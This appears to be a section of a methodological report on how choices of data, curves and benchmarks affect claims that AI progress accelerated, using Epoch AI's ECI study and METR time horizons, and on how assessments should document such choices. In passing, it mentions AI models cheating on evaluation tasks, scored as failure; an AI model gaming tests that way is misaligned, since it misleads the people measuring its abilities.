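A large grid of results can mislead if many of its specifications are poor. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that five choices with two options each produce 32 specifications, but if one option is clearly better for each choice, only one of the 32 (3%) is fully justified. They also simulated a study in which the true effect was 0.20 and ran 1,216 specifications without screening them. The median estimate was 0.01, so a reader who relied on it would have concluded that there was no effect.

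Their remedy is to sort the choices before combining them. If the options for a choice are equally good, the analyst puts them in the same grid. If one is clearly better, the analyst drops the others. If it's unclear which is better, or the options answer different questions, the analyst reports the results separately. In the simulated study, this reduced the 1,216 specifications to two sets of six.

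Sorting gives the analyst a new way to remove inconvenient results, so each exclusion needs a written reason that others can dispute. Many choices will also stay in the uncertain group. Short et al. (2026) observe in *MultiCurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, and the same is true of most choices in AI trend data.

For a claim about past AI progress, the procedure has six steps:

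1. Write the claim exactly, with the measure, the models and the dates.
2. List the reasonable options at each choice.
3. Rule out the indefensible ones and give the reasons.
4. Recalculate the result for each remaining combination.
5. Report the whole spread.
6. Name the choice that moves the result most.

### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

Epoch AI carried out much of this procedure in April 2026 to find out whether AI capabilities had recently accelerated. It used four metrics:

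- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

It prepared the data for each metric in four ways. The first kept only record-setting models, and the second kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third assigned each day the best score achieved so far. The fourth drew straight lines between records and read off a value for each day, so that a period with many releases wouldn't look like faster progress just because it had more data points.

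Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each dataset. The simplest was one straight line. Two others allowed the pace to change, one by using separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models and the other by including a single break. The remaining five bent upwards, ranging from a very gentle curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Four metrics, four preparations and eight curves make 128 combinations.

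A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions were from later scores. It then added one observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test. The main measure, chosen beforehand, was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI also left out single observations or short blocks of data to check whether a few points determined which curve ranked first.

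Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then grew two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data. But several upward-bending curves also did well on individual metrics, so the study supports an acceleration without establishing a precise growth rate.

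WeirdML was the exception, as one straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for its unusual conditions, which allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three accelerating metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check automatically. The study also does not show that reasoning itself caused the acceleration. In the same few months, developers began using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning after the main training.

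The tests also relied partly on hindsight. The analysts drew the line between reasoning and non-reasoning models in 2026, when they already knew reasoning models had done well. This gave the winning curve an advantage that a forecast made in 2024 would not have had. The grid also took each metric as given, so it could not show whether a different set of benchmarks would have removed the acceleration.

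### Did progress speed up in 2024?

"AI progress sped up in 2024" is too vague to recalculate. A version precise enough to test is that the highest ECI score rose faster from September 2024 to June 2026 than it did from March 2023 to June 2024. Those periods run from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 and from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

before: (130.00 − 126.19) × 365 / 464 = 3.0 points a year

after: (162.48 − 136.64) × 365 / 635 = 14.9 points a year

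This makes the later rate five times the earlier one. But neither rate includes the 84 days between the two periods, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. The record rose by 6.6 points in that time, more than it had gained in the previous 15 months. The table shows the effect of counting this rise in either period, along with Epoch AI's two fitted estimates and a calculation with an earlier start.

| Method | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio |
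|---|---|---|---|
| One break, in April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 |
| Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| End points, jump left out | 3.0 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| End points, jump in the earlier period | 7.0 | 14.9 | 2.1 |
| End points, jump in the later period | 3.0 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| End points, starting from GPT-3.5, jump left out | 5.0 | 14.8 | 3.0 |

(The first and last rows use the edition with models up to December 2025, and the others use the edition of September 2026.)

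All six methods show an acceleration, but its size ranges from just under twofold to more than fivefold. Nearly all of that spread comes from the earlier rate, which varies by a factor of almost three, while the later rate stays between 14 and 16.5. People who disagree about how much progress sped up may therefore agree closely about the recent pace and differ over how slow earlier progress was.

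The earlier rate is so sensitive because the record rose in large, uneven steps. For the fit with one break, Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021. The best score in that data rose by 14.6 points in the first 97 days, from DeepMind's Gopher to GPT-3.5, and then by 8.6 points over the next two years, to April 2024. A series that starts with GPT-4 misses both that first rise and the seven points GPT-4 gained over GPT-3.5.

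Counting LLaMA-65B as the first record would reverse the result, since the earlier rate would then be 15.4 points a year, slightly above the later one. This option is reasonable to exclude because LLaMA-65B never held the record. In Epoch AI's extended data, GPT-3.5 came out a year earlier and scores almost ten points more.

The reasoning split needs a similar check, because Epoch AI, for simplicity, counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, four months before a separate "Thinking" version, and scored three points higher than GPT-4.5. If it counts as a non-reasoning model, the rate for that group, measured from GPT-4, is 6.2 points a year, so the exception doesn't matter here.

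### Uncertainty in the early scores

The early scores are much less certain than the recent ones. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because it is a fixed point of the scale. The rate of improvement between the two could be anything from about zero to 7.3 points a year. In the extended data, Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023.

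The acceleration remains even at the ends of the intervals that make the later period look slowest. In that case, the ECI rose by 12.2 points a year from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, 1.7 times the highest earlier rate of 7.3. But if the jump also counts towards the earlier period, the same worst case gives 11.5 points a year before and 12.2 after, which is almost no difference. This is unlikely, because all the errors would have to exaggerate the acceleration, but the data can't exclude it.

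Epoch AI's own checks of the one-break fit lead to a similar conclusion. Resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates. Epoch AI also compared the broken line with a straight one on two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The broken line did better in 90% of the resampled datasets on one score and in about 80% on the other.

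On the actual data, the first score favoured the broken line by a ratio of 13.5. With only 17 record scores, the usual correction for small samples would reduce that ratio to about 4. This still favours a change of pace, but so few points cannot settle the matter on their own. Epoch AI did not compare the broken line with a smooth exponential curve in this analysis, so it did not test for a gradual acceleration.

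### The date of the change

The best-fitting break falls on 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, just after the interval ends. But the method tends to place the break too early because it makes the two lines meet. It can't represent a sudden jump, so it can only fit the rise between June and September by starting the steeper line sooner. The dates therefore don't necessarily show that progress sped up before reasoning models arrived.

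One data point probably also makes the estimated break date earlier. The edition used for the fit lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points and a date of 24 May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 edition lists two versions of the model, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7. The older edition therefore seems to combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Replacing this record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then becomes a record in June, moves the break five weeks later, to about 13 May. The two rates become about 8 and 16 points a year, so the size of the acceleration changes very little.

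However, there is some evidence that progress was speeding up without reasoning models. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points a year, compared with 3 before that. The intervals for these two rates, 7 to 14 and 0 to 7, only just touch. Developers' growing use of reinforcement learning could have improved both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but these scores can't be used to separate the possible causes.

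Epoch AI dates the 40% acceleration in METR's series later, to October 2024. An assessment can reasonably place the change around 2024, but the data don't support naming a month.

### Whether the two series confirm each other

The acceleration in METR's series doesn't depend on the task revision, since the 40% figure uses the old tasks and the April study also found an acceleration with the new ones. But METR's time horizon is one of the ECI's inputs, so the acceleration in METR's series doesn't independently confirm the one in the ECI.

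Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* also lists WeirdML, FrontierMath and the two other named benchmarks behind the mathematics index. Three of the four metrics in the April study therefore use tests that also feed into the fourth.

Epoch AI also gives the mathematics index the same two fixed points as the ECI. Both indices therefore rise by exactly 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, or 17.7 points a year, regardless of the mathematics results. Only growth before, after or within that period can provide separate evidence.

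Shared inputs probably don't fully explain why the ECI and METR agree, since WeirdML is also an input to the ECI but shows no acceleration. Refitting the ECI without METR's results would show how much the overlap matters.

Refitting wouldn't rule out a shared measurement artefact, because both series moved towards harder, multi-step tasks at about the level that models reached in 2024. If scores on the newer tests rise 1.5 times as much for a given gain in ability, for example, steady growth of 10 points a year would appear to rise to 15.

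WeirdML's index uses the same tasks throughout and shows no break, which fits this explanation. But the lack of a break fits Epoch AI's explanation just as well, that developers trained their models for other kinds of work. It could also be due to the short record before reasoning models.

For the artefact to explain the whole change from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the newer tests would have to respond almost 1.9 times as strongly as the older ones, even after the ECI's correction for differences between benchmarks. A partial effect is more plausible, and it would make the true acceleration smaller than the published one. Researchers could test this by running models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tasks that is neither too easy for the later models nor too hard for the earlier ones. Few existing tests cover that range.

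### Which claims survive

The more precise a claim about the past is, the less likely it is to hold under other reasonable choices. The table applies this to five kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Example | Result under other reasonable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The ECI frontier has risen faster since 2024 | Faster under all six methods; no change on WeirdML |
| Rough size | The rate about doubled or more | Ratios of 1.9 to 5.5, with one interval reaching down to 1.3 |
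| Rate | METR's doubling time since 2023 | 165 days with the old tasks, 131 with the new ones |
| Date of change | Progress sped up in April 2024 | Best estimates from April to October 2024 |
| Present level | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating counts |

The claim about direction is the most robust because it only requires one rate to be higher than another. It should still name the index, since one of the four metrics gives a different result. The present level is the least certain because, unlike a growth rate, it often depends on a single model near the top of a test.

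The order differs between series. The ECI's recent growth is better established than the size of its acceleration, because only the acceleration also depends on the earlier rate. Leaving out Pro variants, for instance, lowers the fitted recent rate by just 1 point a year. METR's recent rate is less stable, since a change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

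Some disputes about the record remain even when everyone has the same numbers, because people mean different things by "frontier" or "progress". For example, the growth rate depends on whether Pro variants are included, but neither choice is a mistake about the past.

"Progress" causes more trouble because writers can measure it differently. One writer can cite the ECI to say that progress sped up in 2024, while another cites WeirdML to say it didn't, and both describe their chosen measure correctly. They disagree about the facts only if both mean the same kind of ability, such as general skill at programming. In that case they need evidence about which test measures it better.

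The simplest way to tell the two apart is for both sides to recalculate using the same definition. If their results then match, they disagreed only about wording, and each can report a clearly labelled figure. If the results still differ, they are using different data, methods or judgements about which scores are valid, and they can look for the step where their calculations diverge.

More data can settle some of the factual disputes. Further results for GPT-4 would narrow the estimate of how slowly the ECI rose before mid-2024, and tests on a fixed set of tasks would show how much of the acceleration came from the benchmarks. Whether a Pro variant belongs to the frontier depends on what the assessment is for, so more data would not resolve that question.

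## Documenting the choices in an assessment

Outsiders can test whether a published trend holds under other reasonable choices only if they know which choices the assessment made. Current assessments disclose some of these choices, but often far from the chart or sentence they affect.

### What current assessments disclose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) plots the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete 80% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar chart for cybersecurity tasks in its trends report. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts the notable AI models that each country produced in a year. The table shows where each publication states its choices.

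| Chart | Stated with the chart | Stated elsewhere | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report: length of software tasks | Measure, success rate, doubling time, source paper | Cut-off date for evidence (introduction); differences from real work (main text) | Edition of the data, inclusion rule, harness, interval for the doubling time |
| AISI: length of cyber tasks | AISI's own tasks, 50% success rate, task times estimated by experts, METR's method | Doubling time is an upper bound (main text); how AISI dates models (appendix) | Names and number of models, interval for the doubling time, treatment of cheating |
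| AI Index: notable models by country | Epoch AI as the source | Meaning of "notable"; warning that counts for past years can change between editions | Counts under another inclusion rule |

Leaving out the edition matters most in the Safety Report. The chart's caption there cites METR's original paper, which covers models released up to March 2025. But the main text says the best systems have a 50% success rate on tasks of just over two hours, which matches METR's old time horizon for GPT-5, released that August, so the report also relies on newer data than the paper cited under the chart. Shortly before the report came out, METR's new edition raised GPT-5's time horizon to about three and a half hours. A reader who compared the report with METR's latest figures that month could have mistaken a change in the tests for a large gain in AI capability.

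AISI calls its doubling time of roughly eight months an estimated upper bound in the main text, but not in the executive summary. This means that progress may have been faster. The appendix gives one likely reason. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date. Suppose a model from early 2023 could handle 5-minute tasks at release and 10-minute tasks in the version tested, and a model released 30 months later handles one-hour tasks. The doubling time is 8.4 months using the original version's result and 11.6 months using the later version's.

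The AI Index warns readers about changing counts. It gives 40 notable models for the United States and 15 for China in 2024. For 2025, a preliminary report by a United Nations scientific panel gives 59 and 35, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The 2025 figure for China is more than double the 2024 figure, but the two may not be comparable. If the UN panel also used Epoch AI's database, as the word "notable" suggests, its figures come from a later copy, in which more models from 2024 may qualify, so a fair comparison needs both years from the same copy.

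These assessments also share data. The Safety Report takes its charts of benchmark scores and training compute from Epoch AI and its chart of task lengths from METR. The AI Index takes its model counts from Epoch AI. AISI's cyber trend is more independent because it is based on AISI's own tasks, though measured with METR's method. AISI's comparison of open and closed models uses METR's data, along with scores from Artificial Analysis.

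Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026) reports the UN panel's estimate that AI's task complexity doubles every four to seven months. A range is more cautious than a single number, but this one covers growth from 3.3-fold a year, if doubling takes seven months, to eightfold, if it takes four. Readers also need to know whether the range reflects different start years or uncertainty about one rate.

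### The climate precedent

In *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, Phillips (2026) compares the UN report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. In its 2010 guidance on uncertainty, the IPCC asks its authors to support each key finding with a traceable account, a description in the chapter itself of how they judged the evidence and how far it agrees.

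The guidance also gives certain words fixed meanings. Authors express confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement. Separate terms express probabilities: "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. For AI trends, the confidence scale is usually safer. A probability would imply that someone had measured all the uncertainty, but published intervals leave out the uncertainty from choices such as the start year. Authors should give less weight to agreement between series that share data.

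The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) shows how to report a revised estimate of the past. It raised the estimate of warming since 1850–1900 from the previous assessment's 0.78 °C (measured up to 2003–2012) to 1.09 °C (measured up to 2011–2020). The summary for policymakers attributes 0.19 °C of the difference to further warming and about 0.1 °C to better methods and new datasets, which covered regions such as the Arctic more completely. A footnote adds that this 0.1 °C is not additional physical warming. Without that explanation, readers could have overestimated the warming between the two periods by about half.

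The same approach would help with a figure that Phillips relays from the UN report, a rise in FrontierMath scores from 19% to 88% in one year. Phillips doesn't say which version of the test the scores come from. A model could hardly have scored 88% on the old version, because about a third of its problems had fatal errors. If the 19% comes from the old version, the rescaling rule turns it into about 28.5%. Roughly 10 points of the 69-point rise would then come from the corrected test and 60 from better models. The summary could explain this in one sentence.

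However, the comparison with climate science is limited because thermometers measure one quantity, and a degree means the same in 1900 as in 2020. AI benchmarks are often useful for only a year or two before researchers replace them. METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and again that November, and OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July. An AI assessment may therefore have to separate real change from changes in method in nearly every edition, often without a common unit.

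Climate scientists can also compare several global temperature records compiled by separate groups, although these groups use many of the same weather stations. No second organisation has repeated METR's full series. However, AI researchers can run an old model again if somebody has kept a copy, while climate scientists cannot remeasure the temperatures of 1850 with better instruments.

### What a record should contain

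*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) proposes that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, as electronic components come with data sheets. The questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several apply directly to trend series. Does the dataset contain every possible case or only a sample? Did the creators keep the raw data? Will they publish corrections, and will old versions stay available?

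Reporting standards for AI tests cover details that a general datasheet would miss. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for benchmark developers that includes reporting known flaws and their effect on scores. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers how testers tried to bring out a model's full ability. Ganhotra's 2026 proposal for coding leaderboards includes reporting a second score on a cleaner subset of the benchmark.

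These standards mainly describe a dataset or a test. A trend also depends on choices an analyst makes after downloading the data, such as the start year, so each important claim needs its own documentation. The table lists the fields to document and fills them in for METR's doubling time since 2023.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Measure, models, period, value and interval | The 50% time horizon of record-setting models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days (interval 107–161) |
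| Edition and date | Version of the data and newest model | Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026, before the correction of 3 March; newest model Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Inclusion rule | Test that decides which models count | Models that set a record on release, among those METR had tested |
| Models left out | Names and reasons | Some withdrawn or trailing models; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which METR added to this edition in February |
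| Tests | Tasks and how testers measured their difficulty | 228 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity; human times measured for most, estimated for 29% |
| Invalid and saturated scores | Rules for contamination, faults, cheating and ceilings | Cheating counts as failure; the 34 tasks with public solutions stay in; no model is above the 16-hour ceiling |
| Harness | Software, tools, limits and number of runs | Inspect, with a scaffold chosen for each model; six runs per task |
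| Fit | Formula and weighting | An S-shaped curve for each model, then a straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons |
| Alternatives tried | Other reasonable choices | (a) Old tasks and software; (b) start in 2019; (c) start in 2024; (d) later file with the March correction and newer models |
| Result under each | Recalculated value | (a) 165 days; (b) 196 days; (c) 89 days; (d) about 129 days |
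| Who decided | Person or organisation behind each choice | METR chose the models, tasks and scoring; the assessor chose the edition and start year |

Even a short entry can reveal a judgement that deserves more detail. METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks before the main test and uses the results to choose a scaffold, such as its own software or a product like Claude Code. This helps show what each model can do. But if METR spends more effort setting up newer models, or has better scaffolds to choose from for them, part of the measured progress will come from the scaffolds. The full record should therefore name the scaffold used for every model.

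The inclusion rule also depends on which models METR decides to test. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes tests that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI, but sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. As of METR's May 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published time horizon. An assessor can't correct for this choice but can list the missing models, with their ECI scores where available.

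Epoch AI's April 2026 study is a good example of how to report alternatives, because it also reports the metric that showed no acceleration. An account should also list relevant checks that nobody has run, because a reader might otherwise assume that the alternatives in the table are the only reasonable ones. In the METR example, one such check is refitting the January trend with only private tasks.

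Some fields will have gaps because someone withheld the information. AISI doesn't name the models in its charts and keeps some methods private to prevent misuse. Anthropic's redactions leave similar gaps in METR's November report. The account should include who withheld the information, why, and whether the result depends on it.

### Three levels of detail

Most readers will never open a table with eleven fields. The same information can appear at three levels, each with a reference to the next:

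- **A clause in the summary.** "METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every four to five months since 2023, depending on the tasks used."
- **A note under the chart.** "METR, Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026. Record-setting models released since 2023. The doubling time is 131 days with these tasks and 165 with the old ones. Starting in 2024 gives 89 days. Cheating counts as failure."
- **A full record.** The completed table, the exact data file, the code and a dated list of later changes.

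METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, which makes the full record much easier to produce. The assessor should still save a copy, because METR updates its page. The page has also mixed editions: it listed Time Horizon 1.1 as current, but its explanation of the 50% success rate gave the old edition's value for GPT-5's time horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes.

The clause in the summary should contain whatever would most change a reader's conclusion. A sentence from the Safety Report's list of key developments shows how little space this needs. It says that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, compared with under 10 minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" here means an 80% success rate, which the report's own main text considers probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. The main text also gives the task length as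 25 minutes in one place and 30 in another. A better sentence would be:

"On METR's software tests, the best AI agents of 2025 had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people 25–30 minutes, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier."

The new sentence is two words longer than the original. It replaces "reliably" with the success rate and "now" with a year. It also names the tests, so readers are less likely to apply the result to all programming. The inclusion rule and the harness can go in the note under the chart.

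### Marking a revision

Suppose an assessment in autumn 2025 gives the longest time horizon as 138 minutes, for GPT-5 on METR's old tasks, and the next assessment gives 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks. The figure has risen 2.3-fold (1.21 doublings), but part of the rise comes from the change of tasks.

The size of that part depends on which edition measures the progress between the two models. In the new edition, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is 0.58 of a doubling, so the revision accounts for the other 0.63, or about half the rise. In the old edition, the same step is 1.07 doublings, which leaves 0.15, or 12%, for the revision. The results differ because the new tasks raised GPT-5's value much more than Opus 4.5's. The IPCC could give a single figure for the effect of new methods, but an AI assessment may need to give two and explain which edition it recommends.

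The revision notice can still be short: "METR changed its tasks in January 2026. This raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model did not change." Giving both results for the same model makes the effect of the revision easy to understand. The notice should appear beside the new growth rate, because readers might otherwise mistake the revision for a change in AI progress.

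On a chart, the compiler should separate the editions with a gap or different symbols, and plot both values for every model that appears in both. A continuous line would make the change of tasks look like progress. If the compiler can recalculate the whole series, they should replace all the old values with the new ones and keep the old line visible in a lighter colour.

A new measure can also hide a real change. AISI's trends report used data from Artificial Analysis and METR to estimate that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Later, AISI found a gap of four to seven months on its own cyber tests. The gap on those tests had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it had narrowed, but comparing the later result with the trends report's estimate would suggest that little had changed.

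A log of changes should separate edits that affect results from those that don't. In Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the entry for May 2025 lists a new column order, a clarified definition of frontier models and a new formula for the power used in training. The column order can't affect any trend, but the other two changes might, and the entry doesn't include the size of any effect. In its log entry for 3 March 2026, METR reports that a mistake had affected its measurements, but it gives the size of the effect only in a separate note. A useful entry gives the old and new rules, the number of models affected and the change in the main result.

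### Objections to disclosure

The most practical objection to documenting choices is the extra work. Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets add work, and they advise against automating them because the questions are meant to make people think about their choices. But much of the documentation only records decisions that somebody has already made. METR says that evaluating one model usually takes at least one to two weeks, and writing down the scaffold and the re-scored runs would add little to that. Recalculating results under alternative choices takes more work, but an assessment can limit this to the claims in its summary and the few choices most likely to change them.

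Too many qualifications can also make a summary unreadable. Policymakers may skip a paragraph full of dataset versions and success rates, or remember only that everything is uncertain. Most of these details therefore belong elsewhere in the publication. The summary needs a qualification only when another reasonable choice would change the reader's conclusion. It would need one if that choice moved a result from 131 to 165 days, but not if the result moved only to 129.

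People who want to cast doubt on AI progress, or on its risks, may quote the alternatives selectively. They could cite the 165-day doubling time as proof that METR exaggerates, while others could cite 89 days to make progress look as fast as possible. No format can prevent this, but the assessment can make it harder by putting the most robust finding next to the range of estimates, for example: "The time horizon grew at least fourfold a year under every option tested since 2023, but the exact rate is uncertain."

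Hiding the choices carries a greater risk, because critics may find them anyway. In a 2007 report, the IPCC claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, based on a source that had not been peer reviewed. The IPCC admitted in 2010 that the claim was poorly supported, and opponents used the mistake to attack the whole assessment. An independent review that year recommended that authors give traceable accounts of how they reached their ratings. Such an account might have exposed the weak source before publication.

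The most serious objection to documenting choices is that a written explanation can make a convenient choice look principled. An analyst may try several start years, choose the one with the most striking result and only then think of a reason for it. The explanation would look just as careful as one written in advance. Listing the alternatives helps, because readers can see whether the chosen option gives an unusually high or low result, but the analyst also decides which alternatives to list.

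Fixing the rules before new data arrive is a better safeguard. An assessment that appears every year could publish its rules for the next edition together with the current one. For example:

- include models released to the public by 31 December;
- report results with and without Pro variants;
- count cheating as failure, and also show the result with those runs discarded;
- add a new benchmark only after at least five models have taken both it and an older one;
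- keep the same start year, and show any new one as an alternative.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* would be a good place to try this, since the UN panel plans its next annual report before a meeting in May 2027. The rules should be specific enough to limit later discretion. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. This is sensible quality control, but outsiders can't tell in advance which estimates will qualify.

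Rules fixed now can't remove hindsight from the existing record, because everyone choosing them has already seen the data. For past years, the assessor still needs to show the results under other reasonable choices. Problems will also arise that the rules don't cover, such as a model that cheats in an unfamiliar way. If the assessor changes a rule in response, they should still apply the old rule as far as possible, show the results under both rules side by side, and record who made the change, when, and whether that person had already seen its effect.
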